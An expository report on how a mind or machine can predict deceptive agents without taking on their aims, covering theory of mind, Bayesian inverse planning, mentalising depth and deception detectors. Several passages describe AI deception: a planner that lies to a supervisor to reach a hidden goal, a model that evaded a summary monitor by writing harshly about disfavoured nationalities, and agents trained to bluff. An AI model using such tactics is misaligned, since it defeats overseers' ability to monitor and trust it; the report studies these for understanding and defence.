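# Modelling deceptive agents without adopting their beliefs or goals

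## What does it mean to model an agent without adopting its aims?

People predict one another by working out what others believe, want and intend, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. It usually helps people cooperate, but it also works against liars. To predict a liar, a mind or machine has to represent false claims and bad aims in detail. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers have each encountered the question of whether it can do this without those claims and aims starting to influence its own conduct. In this report, the modeller is the agent that predicts, and the target is the agent it predicts.

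Suppose a company's accountant invents suppliers and pays their invoices into his own account. The auditors check every invoice above £10,000. An investigator studies his record and predicts that the next forged invoice will be for slightly less than that and will arrive in the last week of the quarter, when the clerk who approves payments has the least time. To make this prediction, she represents his aim of getting money and his belief that nobody looks at small invoices, but she does not share his aim.

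Suppose she forges an invoice herself, with a chatty covering email in his style, to train the clerks. She is enacting him, which means producing a character's words or actions, as an actor does. If a year later she begins to split her own expense claims so that each stays under the auditors' limit, she has adopted his aim, in the sense that it guides her choices when she is no longer modelling him.

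Good predictions are evidence of representation if they change when the target's situation changes. If the accountant hears that the limit has dropped to £5,000, the investigator should expect an invoice for £4,900, whereas someone who had only noticed a run of invoices near £10,000 would keep expecting those. The forged email clearly shows enactment but little else, since a careful mimic can copy a style without understanding the plan behind it. Adoption is harder to detect because it shows in what the investigator does away from the task, when nobody has asked her to think like the accountant. Even her split expense claims prove little unless she filed honest ones before the case began.

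### Beliefs, desires and theory of mind

A belief is true if it matches the world, while a desire is satisfied if the world comes to match it. Philosophers call this difference "direction of fit", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains. An intention is a settled commitment to act. The accountant may have wanted a boat for years, but he intends to forge an invoice on Thursday. You can predict what people will do from their beliefs and desires together. In the encyclopedia's example, Jay wants to avoid a woman he knows and has just heard that she will be at a party, so you can predict that he will stay away, even if you have no wish to avoid her yourself.

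The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. The two lists may end up identical, but Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, explains that they differ in how a mismatch is corrected. If the list and basket disagree, the shopper changes the basket, while the detective changes the list. The investigator's file on the accountant is like the detective's list, because the investigator corrects it to match what the accountant is actually doing. Adopting the accountant's aims would mean acting to bring about what the file describes. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, object to building a general theory of belief and desire on this idea. Even if they are right, the comparison still applies to the investigator, because it requires only that the shopper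 and the detective respond differently to a mismatch.

The psychologists Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the phrase "theory of mind", saying that an individual has one if it attributes mental states to itself and others. They called it a theory because such states can't be observed directly and because attributing them yields predictions. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, videotapes of a human actor struggling to reach bananas, then had her choose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff suggested that she attributed a purpose and some knowledge to the actor, but they also took seriously the possibility that she put herself in the actor's place and picked what she would have done. This second explanation is an early form of the idea of simulation, which means predicting a target by running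 one's own decision processes on its supposed beliefs and desires. They proposed to distinguish the two explanations by changing the actor, because if Sarah's choices depended on who was in the cage, she could not simply be picking what she would have done herself.

Neither reading requires Sarah to grasp that someone can be wrong, because she and the actor saw the same bananas. The false-belief task tests for that understanding. In the version that Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith published in 1985, a child watches a doll called Sally put a marble in a basket and leave. A second doll, Anne, moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks where she will look. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move. A child who says "the box" has answered from its own knowledge. A child who says that Sally will look in the basket, and also that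 the marble is in the box, gives the simplest clear case of representing a belief without adopting it. The task does not check whether the child has come to want the marble, so it does not test whether the child adopts Sally's aims.

### Inferring, sharing and caring

In everyday speech, "empathising" with the accountant can mean three things, each of which can occur without the others. The investigator may infer from his deleted emails that he is frightened, feel fear herself as she reads them, or be concerned for him and want his life to go better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* notes that "cognitive empathy" often means only the inference, however one arrives at it. Sharing a feeling counts as empathy proper only if the person knows that the feeling is a response to someone else's situation. This requires a self-other distinction, which means keeping track of whose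 state is whose. Without it there is only emotional contagion, as when a newborn cries because another newborn is crying.

Concern, which the same entry calls sympathy, and shared feeling are not necessarily linked. A person can coolly recognise that someone is in need and want to help. Shared feeling can also fail to produce concern. People in the helping professions sometimes suffer compassion fatigue, and an observer overwhelmed by another's pain may become preoccupied with her own distress. Understanding someone's feelings does not guarantee concern either. A swindler who preys on widows may read their grief very accurately without caring about them.

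Caring about a target is also different from adopting its aims. The investigator might hope that the accountant gets a short sentence and treatment for his gambling, and work harder to stop the fraud because of that concern.

### Deception and its two layers

Unlike Jay, the accountant works on what other people believe. Francis Rhys Ward and three co-authors proposed a definition of this in 2023 that applies to machines as well as people. As Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, report it, an agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition φ when three conditions hold:

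1. S intentionally causes T's decision or action.
2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
3. S does not believe that φ is true.

Ward and his co-authors infer belief and intent from behaviour. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed φ to be true, and would act differently had it observed φ to be false. It intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one action over another. Roughly, if the outcome had been certain anyway, the other action would have suited it just as well. Let φ be "the supplier delivered the paper". The clerk believes φ, having paid for the paper when the sight of an empty storeroom would have prevented the payment. The accountant acts as though φ is false, since he never goes looking for the paper. He intends the payment, because he forged the delivery note to get it and would have had no reason to do so if the clerk had been certain to pay anyway.

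The traditional definition, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), is a little stricter because the deceiver must know or believe that the belief it causes is false. A salesman who vouches for a bond with no idea whether it is sound meets Ward's definition but not this one. Neither definition requires a false statement. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week. She had a date with him the night before, but she replies, truthfully, that he has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks.

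An actor playing a liar deceives nobody, because he does not intend the audience to believe his lines. The investigator's training email is a harder case. If the clerks know it is an exercise, she is only playing a deceiver. If they think it is real, she also deceives them, briefly and for the company's good, but she still has not adopted the accountant's aim.

Some researchers leave the deceiver's mental states out of their definitions. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) counts behaviour as deceptive if it induces false beliefs and serves the AI system's objectives, whether or not the system has anything like an intention. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, define an incentive to deceive without explicit reference to the players' beliefs. Such definitions are convenient for counting harms but less useful for predicting what the deceiver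 will do next. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, contrast a stick insect, whose body fools predators whatever they think, with a poker player, who bluffs because of what he expects his opponent to conclude. If the poker player's view of his opponent changes, he plays differently, so predicting his play requires knowing his beliefs, including his beliefs about what other people believe.

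Predicting him therefore requires modelling both what he believes and what he wants others to believe. Cates and Sreedharan (2026), in *Mental Model-based Generation of Lies for Insider Threat Modeling*, make both explicit in a planner, a program that searches for sequences of actions. In their example, a supervisor sends an agent across a grid to a black star, two diagonal moves to the north-east. The agent secretly wants to reach a white star, but the supervisor will stop it if it strays from the expected path. So the agent falsely reports that it cannot move north-east. With that restriction, the best route to the black star is a longer one that passes near the white star, and the supervisor now expects the agent to take it. The agent follows this route until it is too late for the supervisor to intervene, then goes to the white star.

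The planner keeps two copies of the world state, one as the insider knows it, with the hidden goal, and one as the supervisor believes it to be, with the assigned goal. A valid attack consists of some lies and a plan that reaches the hidden goal. Given the lies, the first part of the plan must also be the start of a best route to the assigned goal. The rest must take no more than κ steps, where κ is the number of steps the supervisor needs to intervene. The planner looks for the valid attack with the fewest lies and breaks ties by choosing the shortest plan.

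Predicting the detour and the late swerve requires both layers. An observer who knew only that the agent wanted the white star and could move freely would expect it to go straight there. One who had only the supervisor's picture would expect it to arrive at the black star.

The investigator has to add a layer of her own because she may know things the accountant does not, such as that his bank has already flagged the account. Researchers call the number of layers an agent can represent its depth of mentalising. Premack and Woodruff estimate that humans become uncomfortable at about four layers.

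### What a language model adds

Researchers can study this question in language models, where they can repeat a modelling task thousands of times and look inside the network doing the modelling. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers train a neural network on many books, articles, code and forum posts to predict how documents continue. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a story completed by the pretrained network behind Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself, and he writes her a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues argue that producing such a passage requires a model of what each character believes, wants and intends. David's deception is minor, but the network already has to model a deceiver, as the investigator does.

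Marks and colleagues call the characters that a network can simulate personas. Developers then fine-tune the network, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. They use dialogues to make one persona, the Assistant, answer helpfully. On this view the Assistant is a character, which complicates talk of the model's "own" conduct, though Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is. The sensible baseline is how the Assistant behaves when nobody has asked for another character. Fine-tuning can change that baseline. For example, training on a narrow fault such as insecure code sometimes produces harmful behaviour in many other areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

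A probe is a simple classifier trained to read information from a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained probes on 800 true and 800 false statements, then used them to score claims that a historical persona would have accepted, such as Darwin's belief in an aether that carries light. They concede that a probe may be detecting something close to belief, such as how likely a sentence is to appear in text, so they also test behaviour. In one test they present the claim as the model's own statement and then object: "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In another they ask a question whose answer depends on the claim. A model that defends the claim about the aether and reasons from it is closer to adopting Darwin's belief than one that only repeats it.

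In a more direct test, Smith and colleagues prompted Google's Gemini to play characters, such as a secret service agent hiding a security breach, then told it that it could stop roleplaying and asked it about itself. It almost always went back to being Gemini. But when they told it at the outset that it was Qwen, a rival model, they found it very hard to get it to drop that identity, and they suspect that this prompt changed what the model believed about itself. The model was plainly playing a role in the first experiment, but may have been doing more than that in the second. It is hard to tell from conversation alone, because what a chatbot says and what it does are both text. Evidence like the investigator's expense claims is easier to find when a model also takes actions outside the conversation, such as running software.

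### Two kinds of leak

A belief leaks when the modeller starts to believe what the target believes. The investigator might read so many of the accountant's invoices that she comes to think one of his invented suppliers exists. The modeller's own beliefs can also leak into the model of the target and make the prediction wrong, as when the child assumes Sally knows what it knows. The barrier against both kinds of leak is called quarantine. A goal leaks when what the target wants begins to direct the modeller's actions, as with the split expense claims.

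Evidence that someone modelling a deceptive agent has come to believe its lies is not evidence that they have adopted its goals, or vice versa. An investigator who comes to believe that the invented supplier is real may be as honest as before. One who has started to steal may have every fact of the case right, since stealing successfully probably requires it. Similarly, a probe might show that a language model that has been playing a swindler still distinguishes true statements from false ones, but this would not show whether it will now cheat a user. Another model might refuse to cheat anyone and yet have picked up the swindler's false account of how pensions work.

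## How can an observer infer the beliefs and goals of an agent that may be deceiving it?

The investigator predicted the next forged invoice by assuming that the accountant would act sensibly on his beliefs and goals. Cognitive scientists call a formal version of this reasoning inverse planning. The observer starts with what someone did and works out which beliefs and goals would have made it sensible, reversing the planner's task of working out what to do from beliefs and goals.

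### Inverse planning

Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, give the example of Alice, who walks past a Korean and a Lebanese food truck to reach a Mexican one. People who see this conclude that she knew the Mexican truck was there and that she prefers its food. To reach the same conclusion by calculation, an observer lists the combinations of goal and belief that Alice might have and gives each a prior, which is the probability it had before she moved. For each combination, the observer then works out how likely Alice would have been to do what she did. The usual tool is the softmax formula, which *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) applies to cartoon characters:

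P(a | g, b) = exp(β × Q(a, g, b)) ÷ Σ exp(β × Q(a′, g, b))

Here a is the action, g the goal and b the belief. Q(a, g, b) measures how well the action serves someone with that goal and belief, minus the effort it takes. The sum runs over every action a′ that Alice could have taken. β sets how reliably she picks her best option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost always chooses the best.

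The last step is Bayes' rule, which multiplies each prior by the probability of every action seen so far:

P(g, b | a₁, …, a_T) ∝ P(g, b) × P(a₁ | g, b) × … × P(a_T | g, b)

The symbol ∝ means that the observer rescales the results to add up to 1. If Alice learns things on the way, her belief changes from step to step. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) handles this by giving the target a belief for each moment. Its program keeps a weight for every combination of goal and starting situation, and multiplies that weight by the likelihood of each new action.

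Suppose there are only two trucks, a Korean one beside Alice and a Mexican one further off. Her preferred food has a utility of 3, the other has a utility of 1, and walking to the Mexican truck subtracts 1. With β = 1, she walks there with probability 0.73 if she prefers Mexican food and 0.05 if she prefers Korean. If an observer initially thinks the two preferences are equally likely and then sees her walk to the Mexican truck, the observer should be 94% sure that she prefers Mexican food.

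The calculation includes Alice's preference for Mexican food only as one possible value of g, with a probability attached, so the observer does not acquire that preference. The observer's own goals come in later, when it decides what to do with the prediction. They stay the same unless they already include an other-regarding weight, a number that sets how much the target's outcomes count in the observer's choices.

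Engineers sometimes add a step in which a machine adopts the goal it has inferred. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare two research traditions that use nearly the same mathematics to estimate people's preferences from their choices. Economists mostly use the estimates to predict behaviour under new conditions. One team estimated what Danish drivers want from a car to predict what would happen if Denmark cut its tax on new cars and raised its tax on petrol. In inverse reinforcement learning, the aim is usually to give the inferred preferences to a machine as the reward it should maximise. Google used 110 million trips to estimate which routes travellers prefer, then trained a system to recommend routes accordingly. If the people in the data were swindlers, the economists' use of the estimates would produce a forecast of fraud, while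 the engineers' use would produce a machine that swindles.

There is good evidence that people's judgements follow inverse planning. Chen and colleagues ran six experiments in which 1,554 participants read short stories about pairs of people, such as two people biting from the same burrito, and judged what the pair wanted, what their surroundings were like or how close their relationship was. Their model, which included a penalty for physical closeness that shrinks as a relationship becomes more intimate, captured the participants' inferences. It also reproduced the way people treat sharing a burrito as a sign of closeness, but a much weaker one if the food truck was running out of food or the pair were short of money. Sharing suggests less in those cases because an action is evidence about someone's mind only in comparison with the other things they might have done.

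The experiments measured whether the model agrees with human observers, not whether either is right about the target. The people in the burrito story were also not trying to mislead whoever was watching.

### An informant who lies when it matters

Suppose one of two boxes holds a prize, usually £1 but occasionally £100, and an informant names a box before each round. Two observers, Ada and Ben, think there is an 80% chance that the informant is a helper, who names the right box 90% of the time. Ada assigns the remaining 20% to a strategic deceiver, who behaves exactly like the helper when the prize is £1 but names the wrong box 90% of the time when it is £100. Ben can only imagine a constant liar, so he assigns the 20% to an informant who names the wrong box 90% of the time, whatever the prize.

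These percentages fit the softmax formula. A helper names the right box 90% of the time if β times the extra value it places on doing so is about 2.2. In the £100 rounds, the strategic deceiver places the same extra value on naming the wrong box.

The informant gives five true tips in £1 rounds, then a false one in a £100 round.

| Probability of a dishonest informant | At the start | After five true £1 tips | After one false £100 tip |
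|---|---|---|---|
| Ada (strategic deceiver) | 20% | 20% | 69% |
| Ben (constant liar) | 20% | 0.0004% | 0.004% |

Ada learns nothing about the informant from the first five tips, because each was 90% likely under both of her hypotheses. A deceiver is nine times as likely as a helper to give the false tip. She began with odds of 1 to 4 that the informant was a deceiver, so the odds are now 9 to 4, a probability of 0.69.

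Ben follows Bayes' rule just as carefully, but for him each true tip is nine times as likely to come from the helper as from the liar. Five true tips therefore divide the odds that the informant is a liar by 9⁵, or about 59,000, and the one false tip multiplies them by 9. He concludes that there is about one chance in 26,000 that the informant is a liar.

In the next £100 round, Ada thinks the named box has only a 35% chance of holding the prize, so she takes the other one. Ben still gives the named box a 90% chance and takes it. If the informant is a strategic deceiver, Ada's choice wins 90% of the time and Ben's wins 10%. Ben would need six false tips in a row to become as suspicious as Ada is after one.

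Ben treated honesty about £1 as evidence of honesty about £100 because the only dishonest people among his hypotheses were ones who lie all the time. Bayes' rule can only distribute probability among the hypotheses an observer starts with. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies this problem in general. To infer what people want, an algorithm needs a model of how wants produce behaviour, and any simple model of human beings will be partly wrong, so the inferences may be unsound even with plenty of data. Ada's conclusion depends on her assumptions too. If she had thought that only one informant in fifty was a deceiver, the same false tip would have raised her probability that this informant was one to about 16%, and she would have gone on trusting the informant.

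The deceiver wants Ada to lose, so she takes the other box, using its goal to serve her own.

A deceiver who knows that people reason like Ada can choose its actions to mislead them. Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, trained artificial agents to do this. In their game, soldiers move around a map without knowing who is on which team. Blue soldiers know where a general is and try to drag him to safety, while red soldiers try to find and kill him. During training, red agents received a bonus for misleading the others, equal to −log ρ, where ρ is the factor by which an onlooker using Bayes' rule would multiply its probability that the agent is red. The bonus made the agents effective deceivers and improved their play.

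In the box game, a strategic deceiver with this incentive would earn no bonus for a true £1 tip, because the tip wouldn't change Ada's opinion. A false £100 tip would multiply her suspicion by 3.5, for a penalty of about 1.2. A true £100 tip would divide her suspicion by more than 7, for a bonus of 2. The deceiver would therefore sometimes tell the truth about large prizes and lie only in the rounds where lying gains it the most, so Ada's list would be out of date.

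Much of the research on goal recognition doesn't consider that the agent may be deceiving the observer. According to *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026), the classical methods assume that the target behaves almost optimally, and they were typically designed for a single encounter. They don't cover repeated encounters in which the target and the observer adapt to each other.

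### When neither beliefs nor goals are known

Ada has left out another possibility. Suppose somebody swaps the boxes before most of the £100 rounds without the informant knowing. The informant wants Ada to win and honestly tells her where it last saw the prize, but its tips are wrong about as often as a deceiver's. If Ada adds this informant to her list, every false £100 tip multiplies its odds against the ordinary helper by 9, just as it does for the deceiver. However many tips she hears, the odds between the misled friend and the well-informed enemy stay at their prior value.

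Smith and colleagues treat beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing any two lets an observer make a reasonable guess at the third. With animals, an observer can usually take the desires for granted, since feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating explain most of what they do, and so only has to infer the beliefs. With language models, they argue, researchers are often unsure about both what the model believes and what, if anything, it wants.

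Smith and colleagues discuss a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained a model to assess loan applications. One copy of the model summarised each application, and a second copy read the summary and decided. The training rewarded the system for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries in more critical language, and the monitor did not detect this. The model may have been planning to conceal something, or it could equally have acquired a habit of writing harshly about certain applicants, with no representation of the monitor. Smith and colleagues think the habit more likely because the training was so narrow, but the summaries would look the same either way.

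The economists Rawat and Rust compare the number of unknowns in a decision problem (the rewards, the agent's beliefs about what each action leads to, and how much it discounts the future) with the number of facts an observer can learn from its behaviour. By their count, a problem with only two situations and two actions has eleven unknowns, but a complete record of how often the agent takes each action in each situation supplies only two facts.

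An observer can infer an agent's beliefs or its goals from its behaviour by knowing or assuming something about the other in advance. Professional tennis players want to win, so one team of economists could assume that goal and infer what servers believe about their chances when they serve in each direction. To infer goals instead, an observer can assume that the agent's beliefs are accurate and watch it in more than one environment. Rawat and Rust report a proof that two sufficiently different environments are enough to determine the agent's rewards, apart from a constant that doesn't affect its choices. One environment isn't enough, because different rewards can produce identical behaviour there and different behaviour elsewhere. For example, nobody could tell the helper from the strategic deceiver in the £1 rounds, however many were played.

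Inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour depends on knowing how competently it pursues them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides an agent into a reward function, which is what it wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes its biases and mistakes. The paper proves that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner. For example, an informant who usually names the wrong box may be a skilled saboteur, or a helper who systematically picks the worst action for its purpose. Both explanations fit because reversing both the goal and the competence leaves the behaviour unchanged.

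Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer can't rule out absurd explanations of an agent's behaviour just by preferring simpler ones. If you measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes something, a planner paired with a reward function is about as complex as the reversed planner paired with the opposite reward function. Some useless explanations are simpler than the sensible one, such as that the agent wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't necessarily help, since a planner can be perverse in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer has to make some assumptions about what rational behaviour looks like, and can't get these from the observations alone.

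In practice people make such assumptions constantly, and mostly agree on them. The investigator assumes that the accountant is not trying to get caught. With an assumption like that, an observer can learn a lot from experiments. Ada could open the boxes in front of the informant just before each £100 round, so that it can't be misled about where the prize is. If it still names the wrong box, she can mostly rule out that it is a misled friend. Or she could promise it half of anything she wins. Smith and colleagues suggest this kind of test for a dog that whines at the door as though it needs the toilet and then plays in the garden. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, it has probably just learned that whining opens doors. If it changes tactics when the owner becomes sceptical, that is some evidence that it responds to what the owner believes.

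Experimenters can vary a language model's circumstances far more easily than a dog's, by editing the prompt. But the edit may also change what the model believes, as the prompt that identified Gemini as Qwen seems to have done. Opening the box works as a test of Ada's informant because it doesn't change what the informant wants.

### Depth of mentalising

The strategic deceiver follows a fixed rule regardless of what Ada thinks. A more capable one would track how much she trusts it and lie once she trusted it enough. To predict that informant, Ada would have to represent its beliefs about her.

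Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005) proposed a framework for this inference, the interactive POMDP. It builds on the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of an agent that can't see the whole situation and so acts on probabilities, which it updates as evidence arrives. The interactive version includes other agents in the situation. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) describes each of these agents by a type, θ = ⟨ψ, b⟩. The persona ψ, which is unrelated to the personas of language models, covers what the agent wants and what it can perceive. The beliefs b can include beliefs about the observer's type, which contains beliefs too, and so on for as many layers as the agent's depth of mentalising allows.

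The framework numbers these depths from −1 upwards. An agent at level −1 doesn't model anyone and treats other people's actions as part of the environment. A level-0 agent assumes that everyone else is at level −1, so it only has to infer their personas, using the inverse planning that worked for Alice. A level-1 agent assumes that others are at level 0, so it can predict what they will infer from its actions.

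An agent can't correctly model one that reasons a level deeper. This is partly true by definition, because an agent's level is one more than the level of the agents it can model, so a level-0 agent with a correct model of a level-1 agent would really be at level 2. The other reason is that complete mutual models would never end. A level-1 agent's beliefs contain a complete model of its level-0 opponent. If the opponent also had a complete model of the level-1 agent, that model would have to include the level-1 agent's model of the opponent, which would include the opponent's model of the level-1 agent, and so on. A finite agent has to stop somewhere, and an agent that goes one step further can predict it but can't be predicted by it.

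Alon and colleagues show the drawback of this in a repeated ultimatum game. In each of twelve rounds, a sender receives one unit of money and offers some of it to a receiver, in tenths. If the receiver accepts, they split the money that way, and if it refuses, neither gets anything. There are three kinds of level-−1 sender. One makes random offers. The other two try to keep as much as they can, but one gains from a deal only if it keeps more than a tenth of the money, and the other only if it keeps more than half. The level-0 receiver knows that these three kinds exist. When it recognises a sender that responds to refusals, it refuses low offers until they improve. When it thinks that the sender is random, it accepts everything, because refusing would not change later offers.

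A level-1 sender can work all this out, so it pretends to be random. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a self-interested level-−1 sender would almost never make, so the receiver becomes confident that the offers are random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply. The receiver keeps accepting, since a random sender is as likely to make a low offer as a high one. The receiver's inference is working as designed, but the sender exploits it to create a false belief that lasts for all twelve rounds. On average, the sender keeps between 40% and 70% more than the receiver expects, depending on the sender's threshold.

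The limit on depth applies only to deceivers that adapt to the observer's own reasoning. Alon and colleagues' definition of deception requires the deceiver to reason more deeply than the observer, but most ordinary deception doesn't. The accountant fools the auditors because he knows which suppliers are invented, and he could do that even if he reasoned less deeply than they do. A shallow observer isn't always fooled, since a level-0 observer could put the informant's fixed rule on its list, as Ada did.

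Alon reports in *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* that agents that reason more deeply about others are better at seeing through bluffs but also tend to read intentions into random or harmless behaviour. In one simulation, a buyer pretends to be interested in the item it likes less, to mislead the seller about its preferences. A seller that can foresee this trick ignores what the buyer does, which protects it from being fooled but also stops it learning what honest buyers want.

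### Detecting deception without explaining it

An observer that can't model its opponent may still notice that its predictions are failing. Alon and colleagues compare this observer to a guard in an ant colony, which could react to a parasite that looks like an ant but eats instead of working, even without knowing what the parasite is. Their system, ℵ-IPOMDP (ℵ is the Hebrew letter aleph), adds a detector for failed predictions to an interactive POMDP.

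After each round, the detector compares the opponent with every type on the observer's list, using two checks. The typicality check tests whether the opponent's sequence of actions looks typical of that type. If an opponent's behaviour depends on what has happened so far, the detector simulates 200 sequences for the type and compresses both these and the real sequence with the file-compression program gzip. The real sequence is suspicious if it shrinks much more or much less than the simulated ones. For instance, a sender that repeatedly makes the same low offer produces a sequence that compresses too well to be random. The reward check tests whether the observer's total winnings lie within the range it would expect against that type. The detector permanently removes from the list any type that fails either check.

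When the observer has ruled out every type of opponent it can model, it stops using its model and switches to a fixed policy. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, this policy is minimax, which means choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad. In games like the ultimatum game, where both sides can gain from a deal, the policy is a grim trigger, in which the receiver refuses all further offers. This hurts the receiver too, but it works as a threat because the sender, which reasons more deeply, can simulate the receiver and predict the refusals.

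One choice of detector settings cut the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's by more than 40%. The senders still posed as random, but they had to vary their offers and make some generous ones to stay within the detector's limits. Without a detector, the receiver averaged about 0.1 per round against these senders. The best settings roughly doubled that against the sender with the lower threshold. Against the sender that insists on keeping more than half, nearly every setting left the receiver with less than 0.1, because the receiver soon began refusing offers. Those refusals also reduced the sender's reward so much that the deception became unprofitable.

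The detector hurts the receiver more when the sender is innocent. A receiver should earn about 0.5 per round against a truly random sender, but even with loose settings the detector reduced this to about 0.4. The mildest settings kept the chance of wrongly flagging a random sender below one half, and the strictest raised it almost to certainty. Alon and colleagues call their detector overly aggressive, and no single choice of settings was best against all three opponents. They also suggest that an oversensitive detector like this could contribute to paranoid beliefs in people, even without an elaborate theory of what others are thinking.

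Alon and colleagues assume throughout that the deceiver knows exactly how the detector works. It can therefore calculate how much it can take without setting off the alarm, and behave accordingly. They concede that the detector encourages new forms of deception and doesn't get the sender to reveal its real type, but it does make the pretence less profitable. In the ultimatum game, a sender that perfectly imitated a random sender would pass, but it would have to be just as generous. A deceiver that didn't know about the detector would not be deterred, and would only discover the grim trigger by setting it off.

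Their zero-sum game has a clearer result. One player picks a row, the other picks a column, and the number where they meet is the row player's gain and the column player's loss.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Game 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Game 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Game 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The players play one randomly chosen game for all twelve rounds. The row player may know which game it is, but the column player never does, and both see their winnings only at the end. A simple row player who knows that it is in game 1 plays the top row, which gives a higher average reward. A level-0 column player infers that it is in game 1 and chooses the middle column, where it loses nothing. A level-1 row player opens with the bottom row instead. The column player wrongly concludes that it is in game 2, chooses the left column,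 and loses 4. The average gap between their rewards is 7 points.

A level-2 column player recognises the bluff. It picks the right-hand column while the row player is still on the bottom row, and wins 2 each round. The bluffer can't model an opponent that reasons this deeply, so it attributes the strange choices to random error and keeps losing.

With the detector, the row player notices that its opponent isn't behaving like any type it knows. It can learn this only from the typicality check, since the winnings stay hidden. It then switches to minimax, which in game 1 means playing the top row, where the worst outcome is 0. An honest row player would do the same. The column player's best reply is now the middle column, and both players get 0. The row player has protected itself without finding out what its opponent believed or how its opponent had seen through the bluff.

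So an observer can defend itself against a deceiver whose reasoning it doesn't understand, at least in these games. Both are short simulations in which the observer knows every possible shallow opponent in advance. How well the defence works depends on the observer's fallback. Minimax guarantees an acceptable result in the zero-sum game, but in the ultimatum game the observer can only protect itself by walking away.

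The detector also signals only that a prediction has failed. An opponent that is more generous than expected can trigger it, as can an honest opponent whose habits the observer has modelled slightly wrong. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that their observer can't anticipate the deceiver's plans because it can't reason about the deceiver's intentions.

Ben's case shows the harm done by that ignorance. Suppose he adds to his short list a detector that flags anything with less than a 5% chance of happening. The five true tips rule out his constant liar. After the first false £100 tip he has won only £5, which would happen to a tenth of people with an honest helper, so he does nothing. After the second he still has only £5. The chance of that with an honest helper is 1%, so the reward check fails and his list is empty. A check that only counted false tips would not have raised an alarm, because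 two wrong out of seven is unremarkable.

Ben now ignores the informant and tosses a coin. Against a strategic deceiver, this wins him half the £100 rounds, up from 10%. But Ada has worked out that the informant lies when the prize is large, so she takes the other box and wins 90% of the £100 rounds.

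## Does understanding another mind mean running a copy of it?

Ada predicted her informant with a formula that turns goals and beliefs into choices. Hardly anyone does that calculation in their head, so people must have another way to predict what someone will do from what that person believes and wants. Philosophers and psychologists have debated two accounts of how they do it since the 1980s. Theory-theorists think people apply a body of knowledge about how minds work, while simulation theorists think people use their own minds as a model of the other person's. This matters when modelling a liar because, if the simulation theorists are right, the modeller briefly has something like the liar's beliefs and desires.

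### Predicting a forger in two ways

Take the investigator's prediction that the accountant will respond to the £5,000 limit with an invoice for about £4,900.

On the theory-theory account, the investigator reaches her conclusion by applying a general principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997), one such principle is that, other things being equal, people who want an outcome and believe that a certain action will bring it about will decide to perform that action. The accountant wants as much money as he can take without an audit, and he believes that an invoice for £4,900 will get it for him, so she can infer that he will decide to submit one. She need not be able to state the principle. *Cognitive Penetrability Rationality and Restricted Simulation* quotes a definition by the philosopher Jane Heal on which her knowledge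 of minds may be just a "melange of low level rules of thumb".

Heal herself favours simulation. She and Robert Gordon proposed the theory in separate papers in 1986, and Alvin Goldman later became its best-known defender. On Goldman's version, the investigator imagines wanting the money and believing that the auditors ignore anything under £5,000. She feeds these pretend states into the system that makes her own decisions, which handles them much as it would real ones and produces a pretend decision to invoice for £4,900. She recognises this state as a decision and attributes it to the accountant. She needs no principle about how people decide, because her own mind already makes decisions the way other people's minds do.

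Simulation theorists describe the decision system as running "off-line". In the encyclopedia's example, Frank is outside a café, wants a beer and believes he can buy one there, so he decides to go in, and does. Somebody who only imagines wanting the beer reaches an imagined decision and doesn't go in. Likewise, the investigator who imagines having a forger's goals reaches only an imagined decision and doesn't forge anything.

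Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols, philosophers who criticised simulation theory, compared the two accounts to two ways of predicting how an aeroplane will behave in bad weather. An engineer can calculate its behaviour from aerodynamics, or build a model of the plane and test it. Simulation theorists add that someone predicting another person doesn't have to build a model, because she can use her own mind as one.

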